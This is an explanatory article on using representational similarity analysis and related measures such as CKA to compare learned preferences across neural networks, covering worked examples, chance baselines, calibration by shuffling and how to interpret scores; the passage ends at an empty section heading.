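# Representational similarity analysis for comparing learned preferences across neural networks, and how to read scores near zero and near one

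## What is representational similarity analysis, and why apply it to learned preferences?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, such as two brains or two artificial neural networks, by how each internally arranges the same set of items. For every pair of items, the researcher measures the distance between the patterns of activity they produce in one system, does the same in the other, and correlates the two sets of distances. Suppose a network responds almost identically to descriptions of a malaria cure and a tuberculosis cure, but very differently to a description of a new yacht. A second network with the same similarities and differences would score high against it, even if no single part of one network resembled any single part of the other.

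Neuroscientists developed the method, and machine-learning researchers adopted it to compare networks. It interests researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, because behavioural tests have a limit. If two separately trained systems make the same choices in every test, they may hold the same values, or they may only behave alike in the tests.

### Representations, preferences and readouts

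A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made up of many simple units. For a given input, every unit takes a numerical value, called its activation. The list of activations in one layer is the network's representation of that input at that layer. In a large language model, the list has thousands of numbers, and the model produces one list for each fragment of the text, so the researcher also has to choose one of the lists (often the last) or average them. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe each item as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. An item here is any input, outcome or category on which both networks are compared; neuroscientists usually say "stimulus" or "condition".

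A preference, in what follows, is an ordering of outcomes or responses that shows in a network's choices or in the scores it assigns. The word carries no claim about feelings or wants. To measure preferences in a language model, a researcher can put many pairs of outcomes to it, record which one it picks, and fit a number to each outcome so that differences between the numbers predict the picks. These numbers are utilities. In one common form, the probability of choosing outcome *i* over outcome *j* is

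$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}},$$

so that equal utilities give even odds and a lead of two units gives a probability of about 88 percent.

Reward models produce scores of this kind by design. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's behaviour, a separate reward model learns from the ratings to score new outputs, and developers use the scores to push the system towards outputs that people would prefer (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, 2025). Usually, the ratings are comparisons between two responses, and the reward model gives each response a single number.

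A reward model typically computes an item's score as **w** · **h** + *b*, where **h** is the item's representation at the final layer, **w** is a list of learned weights, and *b* is a constant. This final map from representation to output is called the readout. Only an item's position along **w** affects its score, so **w** is a preference direction, meaning a direction along which position predicts how much the network prefers an item. A language model has no ready-made layer of this kind for its preferences over outcomes, but a researcher can search for a preference direction by fitting one to the utilities. RSA works on the whole representation, which has thousands of dimensions, and a preference direction is only one of them.

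### Why activations cannot be correlated directly

Two networks can't be compared by directly correlating their activations, because their units don't correspond. One network may have 4,096 units in a layer and the other 5,120, and even with equal widths, nothing pairs the seventeenth unit of one with the seventeenth unit of the other. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, attribute the problem to the lack of a shared coordinate system.

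Brain researchers faced a harder version of this problem earlier. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), who introduced the method under its present name in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models, but had no way of matching a model's units to a brain scanner's channels. They proposed comparing tables of the dissimilarities between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves, and demonstrated this by relating brain scans of people looking at objects to a range of computational models. The idea draws on earlier work in the psychology of similarity judgments, and it had already been applied to artificial networks. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, lists among the forerunners a 2000 study in which Laakso and Cottrell compared the hidden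 units of small networks by correlating their dissimilarity structures.

An early application shows that the method can compare data collected in very different ways. Kriegeskorte and his collaborators compared the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in humans and monkeys. The human data came from magnetic resonance imaging and the monkey data from electrodes in single cells. The dissimilarities correlated across the species, with similar divisions into categories. Kriegeskorte also reports an exploratory analysis in which the human cortex distinguished human faces better and the monkey cortex distinguished monkey and ape faces better. The species therefore differed on the items each might be expected to care about most, despite the good overall match.

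Another way to address the correspondence problem is to fit a map from one network's activations to the other's. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that such maps are hard to establish and generally require a separate data set. Tables of distances can be compared without a map because their rows and columns correspond to the same items in both networks.

### The procedure

The analysis has four steps.

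1. Choose *N* items, for instance *N* short descriptions of outcomes, and give the same ones to both networks.
2. Choose one layer in each network and record the representation of every item: **x**₁ to **x**ₙ in the first network, **y**₁ to **y**ₙ in the second. The two lists may differ in length.
3. Within each network separately, compute the distance *d* between every pair of items. The resulting *N* × *N* table is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
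4. Take the entries on one side of the diagonal, in the same order for both matrices, and correlate them.

The diagonal holds only zeros, since each item is at no distance from itself, and the two halves of the table mirror each other. That leaves *m* = *N*(*N* − 1)/2 distances that carry information: 4,950 of them for a hundred items. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_s\Big(\{d(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d(\mathbf{y}_i,\mathbf{y}_j)\}_{i<j}\Big),$$

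where ρₛ is Spearman's rank correlation. To compute it, one replaces each distance by its rank, from smallest to largest, and correlates the ranks. The score runs from −1, when the order of distances in one network exactly reverses the order in the other, to 1, when the two orders are identical.

Researchers can choose both the distance and the statistic used in the last step. The distance can be the straight-line (Euclidean) distance or one minus the correlation between the two activation patterns, which gives 0 for a perfect correlation, 1 for none and 2 for exact opposition. For the statistic, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) recommends rank correlations because there is seldom reason to assume that distances in one system are a linear function of distances in another. It recommends Kendall's τ_A over Spearman's coefficient when one of the matrices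 contains many ties, such as when a hypothesis predicts only "same category" or "different category", because Spearman's coefficient tends to overrate such simplified hypotheses. A published RSA score is therefore incomplete unless the distance and statistic are reported with it.

In a small example, networks A and B each have two units in the chosen layer. Network A places four outcomes at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2), and network B places the same outcomes at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, 2) and (4, 1). The four outcomes form six pairs.

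| Pair of outcomes | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.50 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 3.61 | 6 | 4.12 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.24 | 3 | 2.06 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.83 | 4 | 3.16 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.00 | 5 | 2.69 | 4 |

Four of the six ranks differ, each by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient is one minus six times that sum, divided by *m*(*m*² − 1):

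$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} = 0.886.$$

Whether 0.886 is high depends on the chance baseline, which is the score two unrelated networks would get on the same items. With only six distances, unrelated networks can agree a good deal by chance.

### What leaves the score unchanged

The score between networks A and B stays at 0.886 if we rotate B's four points by any angle, swap its two units, shift all the points together or multiply every activation by ten, because none of these operations changes the order of the Euclidean distances. The score uses only the ranks of the distances, so lengthening them unevenly also has no effect if their order stays the same. Khaous and Wisniewski note that rotation has no effect only when the underlying measure of proximity is Euclidean. With the correlation distance, a rotation can change the score, because that distance first subtracts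 each pattern's average across units, and rotating the space changes those averages.

Stretching a single direction, however, can change the score. If we multiply only the second activation in network B by ten, outcomes 3 and 4 move to (1.5, 20) and (4, 10). The order of the six distances is now almost unrelated to the order in A, and the score falls from 0.886 to 0.029. Yet the network has lost no information, because dividing the readout's second weight by ten would restore exactly the original outputs.

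Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that a good measure should be sensitive to stretching. They proved that a measure that disregards every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any two representations whose rank equals the number of items, which can happen in practice as soon as a layer has at least as many units as there are items. A language-model layer with thousands of units, compared on a few hundred outcomes, falls within that case. They also argued that scale is informative, because training by gradient descent depends on it and networks that start from different random weights develop similar directions of greatest spread. This is a persuasive reason to keep scale in a general measure of similarity, but a network's preferences may not depend on the directions with the greatest spread.

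### Related measures

Much of the evidence on networks comes from measures other than RSA, and their values are not interchangeable with RSA scores. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activations, one row per item, after subtracting each unit's average over the items. In its linear form,

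$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator measures how far the inner products between items in one network match those in the other. Being a sum of squares, it cannot be negative, so CKA runs from 0 to 1 and has no counterpart to a negative RSA score. Rotation, overall scale and the order of units leave it unchanged, while stretching one direction does not. Because it uses the sizes of the inner products and not their ranks, a few items far from the rest can dominate it.

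Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one cloud of points to lie as close as possible to the other. Zero means a perfect match, and larger values mean a worse one. Rotating a cloud or reordering its units does not change the distance, and neither does rescaling it if the analyst first brings both clouds to the same size. If the networks differ in width, the analyst must also bring the clouds to a common number of dimensions, and Khaous and Wisniewski note that the definition does not specify that number. They also cite a 2021 argument by Williams and colleagues that RSA and CKA, unlike Procrustes distance, are not true distances in the mathematical sense and so do not justify grouping networks into clusters or averaging over them.

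Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only close relations. For each item, one lists the *k* closest other items in each network and calculates the share that appears on both lists. Averaging these shares over all items gives a score between 0 and 1. The score ignores relations beyond the neighbourhood, so two networks could arrange their clusters quite differently and still match perfectly. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid, which it credits to Huh and colleagues, that computes CKA over only those pairs of items that are mutual neighbours in both networks.

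For the four outcomes above, linear CKA is 0.96. Nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1 is 0.5, because outcomes 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbour in both networks, while outcomes 3 and 4 each have a different nearest neighbour in A than in B. With both sets of points moved to a common centre, the Procrustes distance is 0.64 in the original coordinate units. The same eight points can therefore be a near-perfect, good or middling match, depending on which aspect of the arrangement the analyst measures.

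### Why look inside at all?

Watching what AI systems do may not be enough to predict what they will do, because any test covers a limited set of situations, and systems that agree on that set can have quite different internal workings. Sucholutsky and colleagues give the analogy of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by very different procedures. Differences in behavior support a safer inference, since two systems that behave differently must differ in their representations, their readouts or both.

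Two reward models can prefer the same answers for different reasons. Suppose both give high scores to accurate, well-written answers, but one tracks accuracy and the other tracks polish, which went along with accuracy in its training data. They rank answers to ordinary test questions the same way and disagree only when an answer is polished but false. A developer who knew that both models represented accuracy in a similar way would have some reason, though not proof, to expect them to agree on untested cases. It is also useful to know when models differ, because a model that checks another model's work is most valuable when the two don't share the same faults. Sucholutsky and colleagues note that people who build ensembles, which pool the outputs of several networks, deliberately look for networks with dissimilar representations.

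This makes an internal measure attractive, but also easy to overinterpret. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), which treats agreement between representations as one aspect of AI alignment, notes that many studies rely on the intuition that more agreement leads to better performance. The corresponding intuition about values would be that networks with similar representations have similar preferences. That inference needs an argument, because "shared understanding" can refer to at least three different claims.

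### Three senses of "shared understanding"

RSA measures whether two networks have the same geometry, meaning that items close together in one are also close together in the other. It compares the arrangement of the items as a whole, not any output.

A different claim is that the same information is available to a readout in both networks. For preferences, this means that some simple readout of each network's activations could recover a given ordering of the outcomes. Information can be present without being available in this sense. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, give the example of the retina, which contains information about what kind of object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs several further stages of processing before a simple readout could extract it. The same information can also be available in many different geometries. Kriegeskorte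 and Kievit sketch ten hypothetical arrangements of items, and the two classes of items can be told apart in eight of them. The stretched version of network B is another example. Its score against A was close to zero, but every linear readout that worked before the stretching had an exact equivalent afterwards.

The inference is stronger in the opposite direction, but only for an exact match. If all the Euclidean distances in one network equal those in the other up to a common factor, then one network's points are a rotated (or reflected), shifted and rescaled copy of the other's, and any linear readout from one has a counterpart for the other. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the full distance matrix, with suitable treatment of noise, captures what is available in any linear projection of the geometry, whereas one linear decoder reveals a single projection.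 An RSA score of 1 is a weaker condition because it guarantees only that the distances fall in the same order.

The claim that matters most for alignment is that the same computation leads both networks to the same choices. This requires each network to use the information in its activations, beyond a readout being able to recover it. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte reserve the word "representation" for activity that other parts of the system use, which is stricter than the usual sense for artificial networks. They hold that showing such use ultimately requires causal evidence. For an artificial network, that means changing the activations and observing whether the choice changes. RSA, like the other methods they examine, is purely observational and does not provide this evidence.

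Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that if two networks share the same readout (the map from representation to output), perfectly matching representations require perfectly matching behaviour. But separately trained networks each learn their own readout, and they can rank outcomes in opposite orders even when the distances between those outcomes are identical in both.

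## What score would two unrelated networks get, and what else moves the score?

With only four outcomes, the score of 0.886 for networks A and B is weak evidence that they have anything in common. There are 24 ways to assign the four labels to B's outcomes, and each gives an RSA score. Two of the 24, the correct labelling and one incorrect one, give 0.886, and two more give 0.829. If the networks were unrelated, the correct labelling would be no more likely than the others to give a high score, so a score this high would come up one time in twelve.

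The RSA scores for the 24 labellings run from −0.771 to 0.886 and average exactly zero. Linear CKA, computed on the same points and labellings, averages 0.51. Unrelated networks score zero on average under RSA but not under linear CKA, even though the CKA scale starts at zero. An RSA score can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how alike two networks are, such as how many layers the researcher tried or which items they chose.

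### The chance baseline of RSA

The average of zero is not peculiar to the example. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the rank of the distance between items *i* and *j* in the first network, after subtracting the mean rank and dividing by the standard deviation of the ranks, and let *b*ᵢⱼ be the same for the second network. The RSA score is then the average of *a*ᵢⱼ*b*ᵢⱼ over the *m* pairs. A random shuffle π of the second network's labels sends the pair (*i*, *j*) to every possible pair with equal probability, so

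$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathrm{RSA}] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[b_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,\bar b = 0,$$

because the mean of the *b* values is zero. The argument holds for any number of items, any width of layer and any distance, and for Pearson's correlation as well as Spearman's.

How surprising a score is depends on how widely chance scores spread around zero, and this spread is easy to underestimate because the distances between items are not independent. A hundred items have 4,950 distances among them, and each item takes part in 99. If one description is unusually long and lands far from everything else, all 99 of its distances grow together. Treating the distances as independent would give a standard deviation of about 0.014 for a chance correlation, and a score of 0.05 would then appear to be three and a half standard deviations from zero.

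To see how large the effect can be, suppose each distance is the sum of two amounts, one for each item, which measure how far out the items lie. The Pearson correlation between two such matrices equals the correlation between the two lists of 100 amounts, and its standard deviation under chance is 0.10. The score of 0.05 is now half a standard deviation from zero. Real matrices will often fall between this case and that of independent distances, so it makes sense to estimate the spread by repeatedly shuffling the items and recomputing the score. Shuffling the 4,950 distances individually would wrongly treat them as independent again.

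Shuffling items assumes that the items are interchangeable if the networks are unrelated. A set with five wordings of each of twenty outcomes violates this assumption because wordings of the same outcome belong together. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) recommend restricted shuffles in such cases, such as moving whole groups or shuffling only within them.

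### Why ordinary CKA starts above zero

Linear CKA compares inner products between items, including each item's inner product with itself (its self-product). Shuffling the labels always pairs one network's self-products with the other's, and none of them is negative. In a wide layer filled with random activations, the self-products dominate because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Any two such layers therefore get a high CKA score. RSA avoids this problem by leaving out the diagonal of the matrix, where each item is compared with itself.

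Gröger and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the numerator of CKA. Take *n* items and two networks of widths *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ whose activations are independent of each other, with uncorrelated units of mean zero and variance one. Estimate the covariance between every unit of the first and every unit of the second, and call the table of these estimates *C*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

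Every true covariance is zero, but each of the *d*ₓ*d*ᵧ estimates has an average squared error of 1/(*n* − 1). These errors are squared before being added, so they can't cancel.

The paper gives the resulting baseline only to leading order, as proportional to *d*/*n*. For Gaussian activations, simple arithmetic goes a step further. The expected squared size of the covariance table within one network is *d*(*n* + *d*)/(*n* − 1), so for two networks of equal width

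$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d(n+d)/(n-1)} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

This formula is derived from the proposition but does not appear in the paper. It divides one average by another, which is a good approximation only when both *n* and *d* are large. For a width of 4,096, it gives a baseline of 0.8 with 1,024 items and 0.98 with 100 items. Lowering the baseline to 0.05 would require about 78,000 items.

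Language models will usually have a lower baseline than this, because their activations vary mainly along far fewer directions than the layer has units. The average linear CKA over all shuffles is exactly √(*D*ₓ*D*ᵧ)/(*n* − 1), where *D* is a network's effective dimension: the square of the sum of its covariance matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. Gaussian noise in 4,096 units has an effective dimension of about 818 on 1,024 items, which gives the baseline of 0.8. Two networks with an effective dimension of 50 would have a baseline of 0.05 on the same items. The baseline can therefore reach 0.8 in a wide layer, but that figure is a poor guess for any particular model.

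The inflation remains when the networks are related. If the two Gaussian networks share enough signal for their true CKA to be 0.25, the same kind of calculation gives an expected score of about 0.85 at this width and number of items, compared with 0.80 for unrelated networks. A reader who saw either score alone would probably call the networks very similar.

Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If each item has *k* neighbours among *n* items, two unrelated networks share an average of *k*/(*n* − 1) of those neighbours, regardless of layer width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is about 0.01.

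Gröger and colleagues are less consistent about RSA. In their main text, they argue that measures built from all pairwise distances share CKA's dependence on width. But in the appendix with the full simulations, they report that RSA is an exception and its chance scores stay near zero as layers widen. The shuffling argument above supports the appendix. In one set of their simulations, raw CKA between independent noise approached 0.8, while RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed below 0.1. The warning about width is therefore serious for much of the published evidence, which uses CKA, but it is not a reason to distrust an RSA score.

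### Reporting the best pair of layers

RSA's baseline of zero applies to one pair of layers that the researcher chose in advance. Researchers often don't know which layers should correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 such pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above zero.

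If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum across all pairs of layers would be about two and a half standard deviations above the mean for two 12-layer networks, and a little over three for two 32-layer networks. With a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the extreme case earlier, the best pair of layers in two unrelated 32-layer networks would score about 0.3. The true inflation is smaller because adjacent layers resemble each other, so there are effectively fewer independent scores. Gröger and colleagues prove that, even without independence, the expected maximum over *M* pairs of layers exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log *M*), where σ bounds the spread of the chance scores.

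The inflation matters most in comparisons between networks of different depth. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech networks, most of them with 13 or 25 candidate layers, against simple descriptions of the sound spectrum, which have only one. They estimate that being able to choose each network's best layer accounted for 46 percent of the networks' reported margin. They found the same problem with three trained vision networks. A simple baseline challenged these networks in one of twelve comparisons when each was scored at its best layer, and in five when all were scored at the same relative depth. At that shared depth, raw pixels scored higher than all three networks.

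### Calibrating a score

Shuffling can supply the correct zero for any of these measures. The procedure that Gröger and colleagues propose goes as follows.

1. Compute the observed score, *s*.
2. Shuffle the item labels of one network and recompute the score. Repeat this *K* times; they recommend at least 200.
3. Put the observed score and the *K* shuffled scores in order, and take as the threshold τ the score that 95 percent of the list does not exceed. With *K* = 200, this is the 191st of 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
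4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect match remains one:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Suppose two networks have an RSA score of 0.40 on a set of outcomes and the threshold is 0.12. The calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12), or 0.32. If the same networks had a CKA of 0.86 and the threshold was 0.81, the calibrated score would be (0.86 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or 0.26. The raw CKA is more than twice the raw RSA score, but the calibrated CKA is slightly lower than the calibrated RSA score.

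The procedure also gives a *p*-value of (1 + *m*)/(*K* + 1), where *m* is the number of the *K* shuffled scores that are at least as high as the observed score. If none of 200 shuffles reaches the observed score, *p* is 1/201, or about 0.005. In the four-outcome example, using all 24 labellings gives *p* = 2/24 and a threshold of 0.886, so the calibrated score of A and B is zero.

When a researcher reports the best score from many layer pairs, each shuffle has to go through the same search. The researcher applies one shuffle to all layers of the second network, recomputes the score for every layer pair, and keeps the highest. If the 0.40 above was the best of 1,024 pairs and the threshold for the best pair was 0.31, the calibrated score falls from 0.32 to 0.13. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best doesn't correct for the search. In simulations with 2 to 128 layers, Gröger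 and colleagues found that the maximum reported this way still grew with depth.

The calibrated score measures the distance from a cutoff that unrelated pairs reach only one time in twenty, rather than from their average score. It therefore errs on the low side and changes with the cutoff the researcher picks. For CKA, the correction removes most of the reported trend towards convergence among bigger networks, but the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap remains. For RSA with one pair of layers and several hundred items, the correction will often be small.

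### Structure that comes from the inputs

Shuffling the labels breaks every link between the two sets of items, including the link that exists only because both networks received the same inputs. For example, descriptions of saving ten children from malaria and of saving twelve share almost all their words, so a network is likely to place them close together even if training has taught it nothing about malaria. Two untrained networks can therefore score well above zero, and calibration won't remove the excess, because the score is still higher than it would be with the labels shuffled.

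The size of the effect follows from how closely each network's distances track those between the inputs. If both correlate 0.7 with the input distances and the networks have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. Gröger and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Cui and colleagues that uses a form of regression to remove the influence of shared input statistics from RSA and CKA. A simple way to do something similar for RSA is partial correlation. Writing *r* for correlations between the distances in networks A and B and in the inputs I,

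$$r_{AB\cdot I} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AI}\,r_{BI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AI}^2)(1-r_{BI}^2)}}.$$

An RSA score of 0.60 between two networks that both correlate 0.7 with the inputs shrinks to (0.60 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.22.

For preferences, this adjustment can remove too much. Suppose two networks both arrange outcomes by how many lives they save, and each description states that number. If the researcher's input distance includes the number, regression will discard part of the agreement the study was meant to detect. An input distance that includes only word overlap or length may leave other input structure in the score. Researchers can avoid defining an input distance by giving the same items to randomly initialised copies of both networks and checking how much higher the trained pair scores than the untrained pair.

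In an apparent counterexample, Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But their inputs were Gaussian noise, which contains no groups of near-duplicates for a random network to preserve. Descriptions of outcomes contain many, so the result probably does not carry over to them.

### The noise ceiling

Noise lowers scores. An artificial network normally produces the same activations each time it processes the same text, so it doesn't have the measurement noise of a brain scanner. Noise can still enter when one text is used to represent something broader. If a single sentence represents "a cure for malaria", part of the activation pattern reflects how that sentence is worded, and a different wording would give somewhat different distances.

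To measure the reliability of a network's dissimilarity matrix, one can write several descriptions of each outcome, split them into two halves, and compute a matrix from each half. If the two matrices correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown correction estimates the reliability of the matrix based on all the descriptions as 2*r*/(1 + *r*). A correlation of 0.80 between halves gives a reliability of 0.89. Two networks with identical underlying geometry should score about √(*R*ₐ*R*ᵦ), the noise ceiling, where *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the reliabilities of their matrices. With reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.70, the ceiling is 0.79, so a score of 0.75 would mean nearly complete agreement.

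A high ceiling shows only that the measurement is repeatable. Khaous and Wisniewski warn that a consistent error will appear in both halves of the data, so it won't lower the ceiling. For example, if every description of a medical outcome is longer than every description of a financial one, the effect of length will appear in both halves too.

Rounding can also change the score when distances are tiny. In the same study, some untrained and vision networks placed all items in almost the same direction, with the smallest cosine distances around one millionth. Computing the distances in double instead of single precision raised one score from 0.794 to 0.891. Rank correlation is sensitive to rounding because it weights the order of the smallest distances as heavily as the order of the largest.

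### A scale with known points

In most applications, nobody knows the right arrangement of the items, so there is no independent way to judge whether a score is high. Khaous and Wisniewski chose vowels because the arrangement of vowels can be measured independently of any neural network under test. Vowels differ mainly in two resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, which vary with how high and how far back the tongue is. Plotting each vowel category by its two formants gives a map, and the distances between vowels on the map form a dissimilarity matrix against which any system can be scored.

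They took recordings in 15 languages, each with 5 to 28 vowel categories, and scored 27 representations against the acoustic map. Each score is the median over the languages, and they scored each network at its best layer.

| What was scored against the acoustic map | Median RSA score |
|---|---|
| The map itself, passed through the same procedure | 0.99997 |
| Eight pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
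| Three spectral descriptions that involve no learning | 0.85 |
| Four neural audio codecs, trained to compress sound | 0.84 |
| Raw measurements of four formants | 0.76 |
| Nine untrained networks | 0.50 |
| One image model, given pictures of the sound at two frame rates | 0.33 |

These scores compare each network with a reference, so two speech models that each score 0.90 could score higher or lower against each other. The lower rows still give a good idea of how high a network can score without relevant learning. An untrained network reached 0.50 because its architecture passes on much of the structure of the sound. The image model, which was never trained on speech, reached 0.33. Choosing the best layer raised both scores, though the study does not report by how much. Measurement noise did little to limit the scores, since the reliability of the acoustic map ranged from 0.968 to 1.000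 across languages.

Khaous and Wisniewski use the untrained networks as the floor and the map itself as the top of the scale. The models pre-trained on speech cover 80 percent of the distance between the two, and spectral descriptions computed by a fixed formula cover 71 percent. The pre-trained models therefore score only a little higher than the spectral descriptions, compared with how far both score above an untrained network. The floor was 0.50 for RSA, 0.67 for CKA and 0.83 for a similarity score based on Procrustes distance, so the same raw score can be well above the floor on one measure and below it on another.

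The choice of vowels mattered more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew five vowel categories at random from the 28 English ones in these data. For each draw, they computed the gap between HuBERT, a large speech network, and a standard spectral description. The gap averaged 0.0545 in HuBERT's favour, but the gaps from two random draws differed by 0.146 on average. If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the draws would put the spectral description ahead.

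The standard deviation across draws fell from 0.144 with five categories to 0.047 with twelve and 0.023 with twenty. Part of that decline is automatic, because any two sets of twenty chosen from 28 share at least twelve categories. Adding categories made the result depend less on which ones the analyst picked, but it did not favour either side, since the average gap hardly changed.

Grouping categories also affected the scores. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into twelve, every score rose, by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest representations but only 0.03 for the six strongest. The gap between a strong trained network and its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224. Sorting outcomes into a few broad classes, such as health, money and the environment, and averaging within each class may likewise make weak agreement look stronger.

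These results on the choice and grouping of categories come from one language and one kind of stimulus, so the numbers may not transfer to descriptions of outcomes. The same concern applies there, and may well be more serious, because unlike the vowels of English, the outcomes a network might have preferences over have no natural list. It would be prudent to compute the score on many subsets of the outcomes and report how much it varies.

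### Fixed thresholds

Some researchers interpret RSA scores using fixed cut-offs instead. *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats two representations as fairly similar if their correlation is between 0.8 and 1, and as dissimilar if it is below 0.5. The paper takes this rule from two general guides to correlation coefficients in medical journals. Such guides are meant for correlations between ordinary variables, and they can't account for the input structure, the search over layers or the noise in a particular set of dissimilarity matrices.

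The rule gives odd results on the vowel scale. It would count both a spectral formula that has learned nothing (0.85) and a trained speech model (0.90) as similar to the acoustic map, hiding the difference the study set out to measure. The untrained networks, at 0.502, would fall just outside the "dissimilar" range. If two networks in another setting scored 0.4 and their untrained versions scored 0.05, that would be better evidence of shared learning than a score of 0.85 with an untrained baseline of 0.80.

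The rule did little harm where Shi and colleagues applied it. They used 5,000 pieces of code to compare a 12-layer model of program code with versions of it that were trained further on five tasks. The bottom nine layers stayed above 0.8 on all five tasks, and the top layer fell to 0.5 or below on four. Every comparison used the same items and original network, so the contrast between lower and upper layers is informative wherever the cut-off is set. They also tested their conclusion directly by freezing the bottom nine layers during the further training, and this experiment supports it much more strongly than the 0.8 threshold does. On a code-search task, freezing those layers cut training time by 84 percent and hardly changed performance.

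### Negative scores

A negative RSA score means that pairs of items far apart in one network tend to be close together in the other. Small negative scores are unremarkable because chance scores average zero, so unrelated networks will often fall below it. In Khaous and Wisniewski's test with images, a bank of simple edge filters scored −0.057 against the known arrangement, averaged over nine conditions, and there is no reason to read that as more than a lack of agreement. The calibrated score sets all such values to zero. A researcher who suspects a real reversal would also have to look at the lower end of the shuffled scores.

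Large negative scores are possible with a handful of items, as the −0.771 in the four-outcome example shows, but geometry makes them hard to produce with many. Suppose one network sorts a hundred outcomes into two tight groups of fifty. To reverse this, the other network would have to place outcomes from the same group further apart than outcomes from different groups. With Euclidean distances, the average squared distance within groups can exceed the average between groups by at most a factor of 50/49, so the reversal would have to rest on differences of about 2 percent. A strongly negative score on a large set is therefore a reason to look for mistakes first. One easy mistake is to fill one matrix with similarities and the other with distances, which flips the sign.

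A negative score is not a sign of opposed preferences, since two networks can rank outcomes in opposite orders and still have an RSA score of 1.

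## How much do preferences weigh in the score?

Two outcomes can lie far apart in a network's activations because the network assigns them very different values, or because one concerns medicine and the other sport. An RSA score counts both kinds of distance. Preferences contribute more to the score when more of the variation between outcomes lies along the preference direction, and a simple model gives the exact relation.

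### A model with independent features

Suppose a network represents every item by a few features, such as its topic and how much the network prefers it. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, at right angles to the others. The value of item *i* on feature *k*, written *f*ᵢₖ, is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance *v*ₖ. The squared Euclidean distance between two items is then

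$$d_{ij} = \sum_k (f_{ik} - f_{jk})^2 .$$

The difference between two draws has variance 2*v*ₖ. The square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance *s* has variance 2*s*², so each term in the sum has variance 8*v*ₖ². Because the features are independent, the variance of the whole distance is 8Σ*v*ₖ².

Now take a second network with the same list of variances, which has some of the same features and unrelated ones in place of the rest. A shared feature adds the same term to the distances in both networks, and so adds 8*v*ₖ² to their covariance. An unrelated feature adds nothing. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the expected correlation:

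$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{shared}} v_k^2}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{all}} v_k^2}.$$

Suppose the topic feature accounts for 90 percent of the variance and the preference feature for 10 percent. If two networks share the topic feature but have unrelated preferences, their score is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988, so they look almost identical even though their choices have nothing in common. If they have identical preferences but unrelated topic features, their score is 0.01/0.82, or 0.012. With a hundred outcomes, that is within one standard deviation of chance even on the most optimistic assumption about the spread, so the networks look unrelated even though they agree on every choice.

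These figures are Pearson correlations of squared distances. Spearman's coefficient depends more on the order of the smallest distances, which are between items with nearly the same topic, so preference accounts for most of the distance. Numerical integration gives Spearman scores of roughly 0.92 and 0.05 for the same two cases, which would mislead a reader almost as badly. Linear CKA approaches the Pearson figures as the number of items grows, so switching to it doesn't help either.

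### Concentrated and spread-out variance

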